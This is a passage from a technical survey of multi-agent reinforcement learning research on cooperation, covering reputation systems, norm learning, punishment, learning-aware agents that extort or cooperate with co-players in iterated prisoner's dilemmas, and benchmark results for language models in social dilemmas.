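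This works less well in groups. Geng and colleagues also had k players contribute to a common pot, which the game multiplied by 2.8 in the rich state and 1.2 in the degraded one before sharing it out equally. The more defectors there were, the likelier the environment was to degrade, and it recovered only if everyone cooperated. Unconditional cooperation is stable if

k < 2.8 + γ(2.8 − 1.2),

so even very patient learners can sustain it in groups of at most four. In a larger group, one player's defection makes too little difference to the chance of degradation.

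A second study by the same group found that exploration can also rescue learners from defection. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, replaced Q-learning with an actor–critic method, in which one part of the agent estimates values and another slowly adjusts the probability of each move. The agent also gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied, with a weight η. If z is the logarithm of the odds of cooperating, and D is the value of cooperating minus the value of defecting, learning follows

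dz/dt = D − ηz.

The last term makes old preferences fade, so an agent keeps a strong preference only if the difference in value keeps supporting it.

Their game again had b = 5 and c = 1. Any defection led to a degraded state that gave no payoff and lasted 20 rounds on average. Against a co-player that always defects, the environment degrades whatever the agent does, so defecting is better by only 1. With η = 1.5, that difference gives log-odds of cooperation of −1/1.5 = −0.67, so the agent cooperates about a third of the time. When both agents cooperate this often, the environment sometimes stays in the rich state. Each agent then has more to lose by defecting, so cooperation can increase further.

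At a discount factor of 0.9, only about half of the possible starting policies led to cooperation when η was 0.5. When η was 1.5, all of them did except those that never tried one of the moves. At η = 3 and η = 5.5, the same fading also weakened the agents' preference for cooperation.

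## Reputation and social norms among learning agents, from 2021

The Q-learners that settled on Pavlov met the same co-player in every round. In a larger group, an agent meets any one partner less often, and retaliation becomes a weaker threat. Suppose N players pair up at random each round, recognise one another and remember what each partner did last time. If γ is the discount factor per round, a payoff at the next meeting with the same partner is worth, on average,

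γ / [γ + (N − 1)(1 − γ)]

times as much as the same payoff now. At γ = 0.99 this is 0.99 for two players, 0.92 for ten, 0.67 for fifty and 0.50 for a hundred. With the usual payoffs, tit-for-tat needs at least 2/3 and grim trigger at least 1/2. So even these very patient players can't sustain tit-for-tat in groups of more than 50, or grim trigger in groups of more than 100. If the players can't tell one another apart, a victim doesn't know whom to punish.

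Barfuss, Flack and colleagues describe four obstacles to cooperation in *Collective cooperative intelligence* (2025). The first is group size. The second is that people and agents differ in their needs and in how they think. The third is that environments respond to what agents do, often after a delay. The fourth is that the transition to cooperation can be slow at some times and abrupt at others. They illustrate the last obstacle with two simulated learners who share a resource that may collapse if they defect. Below a discount factor of 0.7 the learners always ended up defecting, above 0.85 they always cooperated, and in between the outcome depended on where they started. Near 0.75, learning took about ten times as long as at high discount factors. Some pairs seemed settled for more than 200 steps and then moved to a completely different outcome, so an experimenter who stopped too early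 would have reported the wrong result.

Group structure also affects whether learners cooperate. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) placed 32 Q-learners with separate neural networks on a graph. Each agent played the prisoner's dilemma with randomly chosen neighbours and saw only the co-player's last move. When the chance of a link between any two agents was above 0.2 (about six neighbours each), most runs ended in complete mutual defection. Son and colleagues explain that having more neighbours works like a lower discount factor, because an agent less often faces the same strategy twice in a row.

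### Indirect reciprocity

*Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) defines indirect reciprocity as cooperating with those who cooperated with others, whereas direct reciprocity means cooperating with those who cooperated with you. Indirect reciprocity requires a reputation, a record of past conduct that reaches those who weren't there. Baker's agents had learned something like indirect reciprocity in groups of three, where each could watch the other two play.

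The standard model is the donation game. A donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b, or can refuse at no cost. Suppose a player donates today and will need help later. Let q be the probability that its future donor has heard about the donation and, because of it, gives help that it would otherwise have refused. Donating costs c and brings an expected return of qb, so it pays when

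q > c/b.

With b = 0.5 and c = 0.3, donating makes money only if q exceeds 0.6. If 80% of donors know the player's record and 70% of those act on it, q is 0.56 and donating loses money. With c = 0.1, q only has to exceed 0.2.

A group also needs a rule for deciding who deserves a good reputation. The simplest rule rewards helping and penalises refusing. A better-performing rule, called Stern Judging, also considers the recipient's reputation.

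| What the donor does | Simple rule | Stern Judging |
|---|---|---|
| Helps a recipient in good standing | Good | Good |
| Refuses a recipient in good standing | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a recipient in bad standing | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a recipient in bad standing | Bad | Good |

Under the simple rule, anyone who refuses to help a known defector damages their own reputation. Stern Judging removes that penalty.

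Giving learners a good rule does not ensure that they cooperate. Orzan and colleagues build on a 2021 study in which Nicolas Anastassacos and colleagues found that simple learners with reputations still failed to reach cooperation. At first nobody acts on reputations, so q is 0 and donating never benefits the donor. The same problem keeps two untrained learners from discovering tit-for-tat.

Adding fixed agents that already followed the rule helped, as did an extra reward equal to what the agent would earn by playing against itself. If this imagined game has weight v and the real one 1 − v, and both players can donate, cooperating changes the agent's reward by vb − c. Cooperating raises the reward when v > c/b, the same condition as for q, but now nobody needs to know the agent's record. Orzan and colleagues found that learners cooperated less when they were unsure how far their interests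 conflicted, and that reputation and the imagined game each made them more cooperative.

### Reputation in human and artificial groups

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) tested how reputation affects cooperation in Cleanup, with 120 people in groups of five. Each group played seven episodes in which every player had a different colour and everyone could see how much each player had recently cleaned. In another seven episodes, all the other players looked alike and people saw only their own contribution. Half the groups played the anonymous episodes first. Groups cleaned and earned significantly more when players were identifiable.

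The researchers also trained 120 separate learners for each condition. Besides its apples, each agent received

−α max(c̄ − c, 0) − β max(c − c̄, 0),

where c is how much the agent cleaned and c̄ the group average. This resembles the guilt and envy formula, with cleaning in place of reward. The weights were about 2.7 for α and 0.18 for β, so an agent lost fifteen times as much for cleaning one unit less than average as for cleaning one unit more. For the anonymous condition, the researchers scrambled the information about contributions. These agents also cleaned less and earned less than identifiable ones.

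That match is weak evidence for the model, because its designers had given the agents a concern for their standing and then removed the information it depends on. The agents' division of labour is more informative, since nobody specified it. Identifiable groups of both people and agents took turns cleaning and were less likely to divide the river into territories. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, suggest that turn-taking is easier to discover. When a cleaner walks back to the orchard, the apples soon thin out unless someone else goes to clean, so the others can learn to take this as a cue to go. Five learners moving at random would almost never keep to five separate territories.

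Hughes and colleagues argue that earlier methods for Cleanup, including inequity aversion and payments under contracts, would not predict the effect of anonymity because they don't depend on who did what. They acknowledge that their agents all know from the start that cleaning counts as good behaviour. The agents lose reward for falling behind the group but don't repay one another's good conduct, so the model represents a desire for a good reputation without explaining how a reputation becomes valuable.

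Letting agents identify one another can even reduce cooperation. In a second experiment, Son and colleagues let agents choose their partners. When agents saw a co-player's identity and only its last move, mutual cooperation fell below 30%. When they saw its last five or ten moves, mutual cooperation was above 50% and no longer clearly different from the results without identities. A defector only had to learn to exploit one chosen victim, while a cooperator was chosen by many others and had to learn to resist each of them separately.

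### Learning the reputation rule

In all these studies, the designers decided what earned a good reputation. Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had agents learn this for themselves. In their method, LR2, each agent has one policy for playing against its four neighbours on a grid and another for rating them. If r is an agent's payoff and P its average rating, between 0 and 1, it learns from

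r [β + (1 − β)P].

At β = 0.5, an agent with the best rating keeps its full payoff and one with the worst keeps half. The rating policy learns from how neighbours behave after adjusting to their ratings, much as LIO's agents learn what rewards to give each other. Ren and colleagues report that LR2 stabilised cooperation, partly because cooperators formed clusters.

The formula shrinks an agent's losses when its rating is poor. An agent that donates 0.3 and gets nothing back has a payoff of −0.3. Its reward is the full −0.3 if it has the best rating, but only −0.15 if it has the worst. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this discourages cooperation in a situation that is common early in training. Their method, COOPER, does not change the game's rewards. Each agent rates every other agent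 from −1 to 1, starting at 0.

1. **Gossip.** The agent combines its own ratings with those of its neighbours in a social network, using a learned function ψ.
2. **Play.** It meets a random co-player and chooses its move with a policy π that takes the ratings as input.
3. **Rate.** A second learned function, φ, updates the co-player's rating from the moves in their last two meetings.
4. **Learn.** The agent adjusts all three parts together to reduce

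L = −Σₜ Aₜ log π(aₜ | oₜ, φ(ψ(ξₜ), Hₜ)),

where Aₜ is the advantage of its move aₜ, oₜ what it observed, ξₜ its own and its neighbours' ratings, and Hₜ the recent moves. During play, the policy uses the rating from before the game, but during learning it uses the updated one. The reward can therefore change how the agent rates others as well as how it treats them, and no one has to tell it that a high rating is good.

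A single COOPER agent could adapt to groups that already had a rule. Among agents that defected on anyone rated below 0.5, it cooperated until its rating was high enough for them to cooperate in return. When it was at the centre of the network, its good ratings of others spread, and they began to cooperate with one another too. In a mixed group, it cooperated slightly less with unconditional cooperators than with the rest, but did not fully exploit them. Song and colleagues attribute this restraint to concern for its reputation.

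Song and colleagues then trained groups of only COOPER agents, which they call self-play, though each agent had its own networks and rewards. Without gossip, cooperation fell, and without the function φ it did not develop. When every agent could gossip with every other, they learned a rule unlike any in the table above. Receiving help lowered an agent's rating by about 1 and being refused raised it by about 1, so the rating worked like a record of favours owed.

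In the researchers' two-player illustration, with b = 0.5 and c = 0.3, both players help in the first round and earn 0.2 each. Both ratings fall to −1, so both refuse in the second round and earn nothing. Their ratings then return to 0, and the cycle repeats. Song and colleagues call this a Nash equilibrium, because a player that refuses once earns 0.5 and then has to repay 0.3, which leaves it no better off. But in this simplified version, at least, the rule doesn't deter a player that always refuses. That player earns 0.5 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 0.25, while a player that follows the rule averages 0.1.

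### What happens as the group grows

Cooperation also fell in larger groups. These results are for the harder donation game, with b = 0.5 and c = 0.3, on scale-free networks, where a few agents have many links and most have few. All three groups trained for 30,000 steps.

| Agents | Steps per episode | Episodes | Average links between two agents | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 600 | 1.5–1.7 | 0.726 |
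| 30 | 150 | 200 | 2.4–2.6 | 0.398 |
| 60 | 300 | 100 | 2.9–3.1 | 0.336 |

Longer episodes kept the number of meetings between any two agents at about five, so the fall in cooperation isn't due to partners meeting less often. Song and colleagues think news travels too slowly through the larger networks. This fits the condition q > c/b, since donating benefits an agent in this game only if its chance of being recognized and helped in return is above 60%, and a modest delay could push it below that. But the larger groups also had far fewer episodes to learn from. The figures show that larger groups need more training to cooperate, but not whether they would eventually catch up.

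Giving ten agents initial ratings of 1 instead of 0 also cut cooperation from 0.726 to 0.38, about as much as tripling the group did. When agents could misreport their ratings, cooperation fell to 0.47.

Without gossip, short paths have the opposite effect. Son and colleagues compared networks with the same average number of neighbours but different path lengths. Mutual defection stayed below 60% when the average path was longer than 3.5 links, and rose above 90% in some networks with paths shorter than 3. Defection spreads from neighbour to neighbour, so it travels through a well-connected network as easily as a reputation would.

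### Who pays to punish

A reputation affects how others treat an agent later. A social norm, a shared classification of behaviour as permitted or not, can also rely on immediate punishment. But the punisher usually has to give something up. In McKee and colleagues' version of Cleanup, a player could give up 4 points to take 40 from someone else. Suppose a fine would get an idle player to clean, giving each of the other four players 3 more points from apples. Together they would gain 12 points, but the player who imposed the fine would give up 4 to gain 3, so each would rather someone else did it. This is the second-order problem, in which punishment protects a public good but is itself a public good. Punishing those who fail to punish has the same drawback.

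Learners must also discover that punishment is useful. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, studied a foraging game in which some berries were poisonous but harmed the eater only later. A taboo on these berries helped, because punishment came at once and the agents could connect it with what they had eaten. The researchers then added a second taboo, on a harmless berry. With both taboos, agents learned to punish violations and obey taboos faster and more reliably, and they did better in the middle stages of learning. This is probably because the pointless rule gave them more occasions to punish and more chances to learn that breaking a taboo brings punishment. The result supports pointless rules as an aid to learning, but it is weaker evidence of their value once agents have learned to enforce the useful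 rule.

### Learning from public sanctions

In the foraging game, the taboos came from the designers. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let them develop. Agents could zap one another with a beam, and everyone received a record of each opportunity to zap, what the agent with the opportunity saw, and whether it fired. From this record, each agent trained a classifier to predict whether the group would punish what it was seeing. It then received an extra reward:

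- +α for zapping someone when the classifier put the chance of group disapproval at 50% or more;
- −β for zapping someone when the classifier put it lower;
- 0 for not zapping.

In one game, agents could replant berry patches in red, green or blue, and each colour grew faster the more of it there was. Half the agents got double reward from red berries and the other half from green. The other game, a version of Cleanup, had two kinds of pollution, and apples grew only if the agents concentrated on removing one of them. In both games, agents had to agree on a goal as well as share the work. An agent's colour showed what work it had last done, and grey usually meant it had done none.

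Agents with the classifier were more likely to settle on one colour or one kind of pollution, and earned more reward on average than ordinary learners, even after subtracting the rewards lost through punishment. They zapped as often as ordinary learners in the berry game and more often in Cleanup, so the gain came from aiming punishment better. When agents learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves, they still beat ordinary learners but did worse than with the public record. The researchers had to stop training the classifier after a while, because otherwise the group's rewards rose early and then fell. Perhaps the classifier lost its ability to recognise violations that had become rare.

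The extra reward solves the second-order problem because the designer rewards agents for punishing. The agents determined only what to punish, and they could choose badly. When a pattern arose by chance in early behaviour, agents increasingly punished departures from it until it became a norm. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. If an ordinary berry is worth 1, every agent in those groups got 1 per berry, while settling on red or green would have given an average of 1.5. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to the arbitrariness of human norms.

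### Newcomers and hidden norms

An agent that joins an established group has to find out what its norms are. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, tested this with 50 arbitrary norms, so that language models couldn't rely on customs they already knew. The norms fall into four families:

- **access** (12 norms), such as which door to leave by;
- **procedure** (11), such as moving only on certain turns;
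- **coordination** (16), such as the shape of a queue;
- **allocation** (11), such as the order in which people may take seats.

The newcomer has two errands in a simulated place such as a café, shared with five to nine scripted agents. It can break the norm, but it loses reward when it does. A red cross appears for one step on any agent that breaks the norm, and at least one scripted agent does so during the learning period. After 200 steps, the newcomer's written belief about the norm is final, and the newcomer faces new episodes in the same place and in an unfamiliar one. The shortest route always breaks the norm. Joint success means completing both errands without breaking the norm.

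| Newcomer | Joint success, same place | Joint success, new place | Errands completed, same place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Best of four small open models | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| Best deep Q-network | 12.7% | 2.0% | 16.0% |
| People, best result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |
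| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when it knew the norm, so most of its failures came from not working the norm out. The Q-networks trained from scratch for a million steps on each norm. One completed every errand without penalties but only 10.7% with them, so the penalties kept it from learning the task. The human figure shows that the norms are learnable, but it overstates how well a typical person would do because it counts only the best result for each norm. Fifty people tried two norms each from a set of 25, or about four people per norm.

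Opus 5 succeeded on 69.4% of access tests and 66.7% of coordination tests, but only 30.3% of allocation tests. Allocation was also the hardest family for people, who succeeded on 67% of those tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on allocation (48.5%) but much worse on coordination (20.8%).

The models weren't simply copying what others did. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved perfectly and gave all the scripted agents an extra habit unrelated to the norm. The model never mistook the habit for the norm and kept a perfect score on six of the eight.

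The models learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that agents had to stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. It believed this from step 40 to step 96, while other agents broke the supposed rule 173 times without being sanctioned, and dropped the belief only after its own move was sanctioned. People mostly reported learning from watching others, or equally from watching others and from their own mistakes. The stronger models' beliefs improved during the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although violations continued.

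The models' memory may explain part of this. They could see only the last ten steps and a permanent list of violations, so compliant behaviour soon dropped out of view. But that can't explain why they learned less from others' violations, which stayed on the list. An agent with this weakness has to break a norm to learn it, and gets little from the public record that helped Vinitsky and colleagues' agents.

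Li and colleagues tried to teach the skill to Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, using reinforcement learning on 33 norms, and then tested it on the other 17.

| Training task | Joint success | Errands completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Pick the norm from a list | 3.9% | 33.3% |
| Choose a permitted action | 2.0% | 43.1% |
| Judge another agent's action | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Choose actions and judge others' | 13.7% | 44.1% |

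With three tests per norm, 13.7% is 7 successes out of 51. Even the trained models hardly changed their beliefs in response to what other agents did. A larger model might gain more, since this one completed fewer than a quarter of its errands before training.

NormGym also makes the newcomer's job easier than it would be among other learners. Its norms never change, and the simulator marks every violation immediately, without any member of the group giving up reward. If agents had to give up reward to punish violations, they would leave some unmarked, and a newcomer could mistake those for permitted behaviour.

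## Cooperation from varied training partners, from 2024

NormGym's newcomers always join scripted agents. An agent placed among other learners may not know whether its partner is adapting to it or would behave the same way regardless. Two Google studies suggest that training under this uncertainty can lead selfish agents to cooperate. According to the studies, the agents first learn to extort their partners, and extortion turns into cooperation when two extorters meet.

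### Learning from a co-player's learning

M-FOS steers a co-player from a separate level that acts once per episode. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, combine both levels in a single policy. Their agent is a recurrent network that processes the history of play across many episodes, whereas a naive learner uses only the current one. The co-player updates its policy after each episode, so the agent can detect when a co-player it punished in one episode cooperates more in the next, and act on that.

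Training such a policy means crediting each move with its effect on what the co-player learns. A reinforcement learner usually plays a batch of B games in parallel and updates from their average. One move in one game therefore shifts the update only slightly, by about 1/B, but the update then changes the co-player's behaviour in all B games. The method, COALA-PG, follows the gradient

∇J = E[ Σ_b Σₜ ∇log π(a_b,ₜ | h_b,ₜ) · (1/B)( N_b,ₜ + Σ_b′ L_b′,ₜ ) ],

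where a_b,ₜ is the agent's move at step t of game b, h_b,ₜ the history it has seen there, N_b,ₜ the reward still to come in the current episode of that game, and L_b′,ₜ the reward in all later episodes of game b′.

Suppose the batch has B = 16 games, and a single defection gains the agent 1 point now but teaches the co-player to cooperate less, which loses the agent 0.1 points later in each game. The total effect is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so COALA-PG makes defection less likely. The M-FOS gradient, as Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed it from its published code, averages the later rewards over the batch but counts the current reward in full. The total is then 1 − 0.1 = +0.9, so M-FOS makes defection more likely. As the batch grows, M-FOS gives less weight to the co-player's learning.

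COALA-PG needs co-players that start afresh and learn while the agent observes them, but it doesn't need their parameters or the derivatives of their learning rules.

### How extortion can turn into cooperation

Both Google studies use a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector scores 2, a lone cooperator scores −1, and the players each score 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. Meulemans and colleagues began with policies that remember only the previous round, for which they could calculate gradients exactly. Agents trained to shape naive learners learned to extort them, even when they started from permanent defection. Their strategies were close to the family that Press and Dyson had described. When two of these extorters then trained against each other, both became cooperative.

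An extorter gives its partner a reason to cooperate, and these two were still learning, so each could respond to that incentive. Two fixed extorters, by contrast, end up defecting. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, derive the condition for this incentive when a player responds only to its partner's last move. Suppose the player cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperates and q after its partner defects. Each extra cooperative move by the partner lowers the partner's payoff by 1 but raises it by 2(p − q) in the long run. The partner therefore gains by cooperating more whenever p − q is above 1/2.

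One extortion strategy for this game has p = 5/7 and q = 0. Against a partner that always cooperates, it earns about 1.29 a round and the partner earns about 0.43. Its p − q is above 1/2, which is necessary to get the partner to cooperate. When two of these extorters play each other, and each changes its p and q in small steps that raise its own payoff, Wolfe and Plotkin's formulas imply that the two identical players move along a curve on which (1 − p)² + q² stays constant.

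| Stage | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Overall cooperation | Payoff each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.71 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Midway | 0.80 | 0.20 | 50% | 0.5 |
| End | 1 | 0.29 | 100% | 1 |

They finish as generous tit-for-tat players. Unresponsive learners, with p = q, drift to mutual defection. Extortion helps learners cooperate by raising p − q above the threshold. But if each extorter demands more than about 4.6 times its partner's gain, p − q falls to 1/2 during learning and the players get stuck at partial cooperation.

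An agent still has to learn extortion first, which requires partners it can extort. Groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection, while mixed groups of naive and learning-aware agents learned to cooperate. Training with naive partners moved the learning-aware agents from defection towards extortion, and training with each other then moved them from extortion towards cooperation. In the mixed group, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, because an agent that sometimes rewards cooperation teaches its naive partners to cooperate. Mutual tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium either, because other strategies teach naive partners faster. The agents that abandoned tit-for-tat still cooperated fully with each other.

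Meulemans and colleagues use the same account to explain a puzzling result with LOLA. Two LOLA agents cooperate if they look a few of the co-player's learning steps ahead, but do badly if they look 20 steps ahead. The imagined co-player stays close to the real one, which is itself an extorter, over a few steps, but turns into an ordinary naive learner over many. Each agent then prepares to exploit a naive learner when its real co-player is an extorter. Adding the ordinary gradient against the real co-player improved the results.

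### Neural networks and a two-player Cleanup

The agents used recurrent networks instead of one-round strategies, and each played its partner for 20 episodes of ten rounds. Three-quarters of the partners were naive learners and the rest were learning-aware, but agents were not told which kind they faced. Agents trained with COALA-PG cooperated with one another but extorted naive learners, mostly by cooperating early to teach them and exploiting them towards the end. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same network with the M-FOS gradient, or with a gradient that ignored the parallel games, the learning-aware agents defected against each other.

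This compares gradients, since the baselines used the same network as COALA-PG instead of the original M-FOS design. Lu and colleagues did get M-FOS agents to cooperate by using exact payoffs instead of sampled games. M-FOS agents also cooperated here when their learning-aware partners used COALA-PG. Each side then averaged about 0.85 a round, while steady mutual cooperation would have earned each 1.

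The harder test was CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of Cleanup on a five-by-four grid. Dirt keeps appearing in a river column, and apples stop growing in the orchard column once there are three patches of dirt. Each agent can also freeze the other for five steps. Against naive partners, COALA-PG agents earned more than the baselines, cleaned less than their partners and got them to use the freezing beam less often. The naive partners also earned more than they did with the baseline agents. In mixed groups, COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more equally with one another than the baselines did, and attacked less.

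All these network results come from five training runs per method. In the mixed CleanUp-lite groups, the naive partners started as copies of the trained agents, because learning the game from scratch would have taken too many episodes. The agents in those groups therefore learned differently but began with the same skills.

### Working out the co-player within one game

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, asked whether agents need to watch a co-player's training. A network with memory can adapt to its co-player during a game without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. Such an agent learns on two timescales. Within a game it adjusts to its co-player much as a naive learner would, and between games training changes how it adjusts.

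The agents played games of 100 rounds. Half of the games were against another learning agent, and half were against a fixed strategy made of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents had to infer which kind of partner they had from play alone.

Weis and colleagues trained agents in two ways. One was a standard actor–critic method. The other, predictive policy improvement (PPI), is a practical version of the embedded agent that predicts its own behaviour along with everyone else's. A single network learns to predict the next move, observation and reward. The agent uses it to simulate the next 15 rounds after each possible move a, averages the simulated rewards to get an estimate Q̂(h, a) given the history h, and plays

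π(a | h) ∝ p(a | h) · exp(β Q̂(h, a)),

where p(a | h) is the network's prediction of its own move and β is 0.01. If the network expects to cooperate half the time, and the simulations favour cooperation by 8 points, the agent cooperates 52% of the time. It then plays 20,000 games this way, adds them to its data and retrains the network on everything so far. Over 30 such phases, small improvements can accumulate. Before the first phase, the network learns from 200,000 games between random strategies.

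Weis and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this loop has resting points at which no small change to a network improves its predictions. They did not prove that the agents cooperate there. Like embedded agents, PPI agents might cooperate only because of untested beliefs about how the other agent would punish defection. The actor–critic agents are a useful check because they cooperated without simulating anything.

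### Taking the mechanism apart

Weis and colleagues trained the agents on one part of the problem at a time to see how cooperation arose. The last three rows of the table show the full mixture and two variations on it.

| Training partners | PPI agents | Actor–critic agents |
|---|---|---|
| Random strategies only | Find the best reply within a game | Same |
| A frozen agent from the first row | Extort it, earning about 0.9 a round | Exploit it, earning about 1.25 a round |
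| Two agents from the second row, trained together | Cooperate | Move towards cooperation, but some runs fall back to defection |
| Learners and random strategies, unlabelled | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| The same mixture, labelled | Defect | Defect |
| Another learner only | Defect | Defect |

The second row follows almost by definition from the first. Press and Dyson's extortion strategies remember only one round, so they belong to the same family as the random partners. The best reply to an extortion strategy is to cooperate fully, so an agent that has learned to find the best reply to any strategy in the family will give in to an extorter.

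In the third experiment, each extorter got the other to cooperate more as the game went on. Training then reinforced this, so later games were more cooperative too. PPI agents showed this pattern across ten runs, but actor–critic agents, tested over five runs, did not always keep cooperating.

The full mixture produced cooperation with both methods, again across ten runs. Partway through training, both types of agent tried to extort their partners early in a game, and cooperation between learners then rose. The agents mostly defected against random strategies that did not behave like tit-for-tat.

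In the labelled version, agents received the exact probabilities of a random strategy, or a row of zeros if the partner was a learner. They no longer had to infer anything, and pairs of learners ended in mutual defection. Pairs of learners also ended in mutual defection when there were no random strategies. For PPI, that experiment also replaced the initial training games with random moves, so it changed two things. The actor–critic agents had no such initial training and still ended in mutual defection, so the loss of varied partners is enough to explain their result.

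### Other explanations

Agents probably did not learn to cooperate just from what works against most of the random strategies, because in a long game constant cooperation earns more than constant defection against only about 7% of strategies drawn this way. But a few reciprocators might still lead agents to cooperate if agents cannot at first tell them from learners. An agent that opens cautiously, in case its partner reciprocates, would treat other learners the same way. Labelling partners or removing the random strategies would stop this carry-over, so both variations fit this simpler explanation as well as they fit mutual extortion.

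The better evidence for extortion comes from the separate experiments and the games partway through training, though the actor–critic results there suggest that something else also contributes. Two extorters playing only each other sometimes went back to defection, while agents in the full mixture cooperated. The random strategies may keep agents responsive after they have stopped extorting each other. An experiment that kept the varied partners but made extortion unprofitable would help separate the two explanations.

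Wolfe and Plotkin show that variety can produce cooperation without extortion or inference. They simulated 2,500 naive learners, each using one strategy against everyone. When all had the same learning rate, the population ended in permanent defection. When the rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39, it ended in generous tit-for-tat. Everyone stopped forgiving defection early on, but some slow learners still reciprocated cooperation at that point because their strategies had changed less. With enough reciprocators left, the others gained by reciprocating too.

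Differences in learning rate also let cooperation recover. After random disturbances, populations with varied learning rates returned to reciprocity in all 500 simulations, while uniform populations never did. But the mechanism depends on a large population, and populations of ten gave inconsistent results. In a large population, small random errors in learning could take the place of differences in rate, but an isolated pair of learners with such errors still ended in defection. The mechanism is therefore an alternative route to cooperation in large groups, but a poor explanation of the results Weis and colleagues found in pairs.

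### Partners that refuse to be extorted

Extortion works only on a partner that prefers a small gain to none. If each player can either extort with p = 5/7 or give in and always cooperate, their payoffs form a game of Chicken.

| | Co-player gives in | Co-player extorts |
|---|---|---|
| **Give in** | 1, 1 | 0.43, 1.29 |
| **Extort** | 1.29, 0.43 | 0, 0 |

Two extorters have a reason to soften, but each does better if only the other softens. The earlier example ended fairly because the players were identical and learned at the same speed. If one had stopped learning, the other would have given in and accepted 0.43.

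A partner can refuse extortion by playing tit-for-tat or by always defecting. Tit-for-tat leaves an extorter with nothing in the long run, so an extorter that is still learning would do better to cooperate fairly. If the partner always defects, the extorter has nothing to gain by cooperating. The mechanism should therefore still work with stubborn partners that reward cooperation, but not with partners that always defect. Weis and colleagues did not test partners selected for either kind of refusal.

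The closest evidence comes from Lee and colleagues' tournament, where exploitative shapers crashed into DUOS in Chicken. A reconstruction of COALA-PG trained only against naive learners also came last of nine methods in the tournament's prisoner's dilemma, and scored poorly against a copy of itself. This agrees with Meulemans and colleagues' claim that agents trained only with naive partners learn extortion, but it does not test the mixed training they recommend.

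DUOS exploits naive learners but cooperates with its copy. This is not clear independent support for the role of mutual extortion, because when two copies met in training, the program credited each with the average of their payoffs. A lone defection brings the pair less than mutual cooperation, so averaging removed the temptation to defect. DUOS would have had reason to cooperate with its copy even if mutual extortion had no effect.

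### Mistakes, endings and larger games

Agents in Weis and colleagues' game never made a move by accident. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) examines accidental moves among agents that estimate each other's intentions from their actions. After an accidental defection, one agent may suspect hostility and retaliate, and the other then correctly reads the retaliation as hostile. Two such agents could end up in lasting conflict, but they recovered when playing against tit-for-tat, which holds no beliefs about its co-player. These agents work differently from Weis and colleagues', but the result is a warning that two accurate observers can be less stable than one observer facing a fixed strategy.

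The fixed length of 100 rounds is another weakness, since a known last round undermines cooperation in theory. Weis and colleagues argue that their networks are small enough to behave as though the game had no end. Defecting in the last round also gains little, raising a cooperator's total only from 100 to 101. A larger network that could count rounds might still learn to defect in the last round, and then in the round before it.

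Larger networks might also learn to recognise other learners from their first few moves. That could recreate the conditions of the labelled experiment, in which learners defected against each other. Outside simulations, agents often have names or known owners, so they may have such labels from the start.

The choice of random strategies also matters, because if every fixed partner ignored what the agent did, defection would always be the best reply and the agent would have nothing to infer. The pool needs partners whose best replies differ, and a designer would have to find them for each new game. Weis and colleagues did this for one two-player game with two moves. As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a direct replication or tried the same mixture in a game like Cleanup.

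## Training language models in social dilemmas, from 2024

The agents in Weis and colleagues' experiments learned about their co-players only by playing the game. A language model starts the game already trained on text about promises, fair shares and the prisoner's dilemma, and its developers have usually also trained it to be considerate. Prompting studies, which leave the model's weights unchanged, show how it behaves with this background. Testing whether that behaviour survives reinforcement learning on the game's payoffs requires training the model in the game.

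### Prompted models in the prisoner's dilemma

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) compared 25 models on 38 games. The models were about equally good at coordinating and at reasoning several steps ahead, but they differed widely in the prisoner's dilemma. With the usual payoffs and an announced length of ten rounds, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot experiments. The last two columns below cover all ten of Affonso's cooperation games.

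| Model | Cooperation | After the co-player cooperated | After it defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
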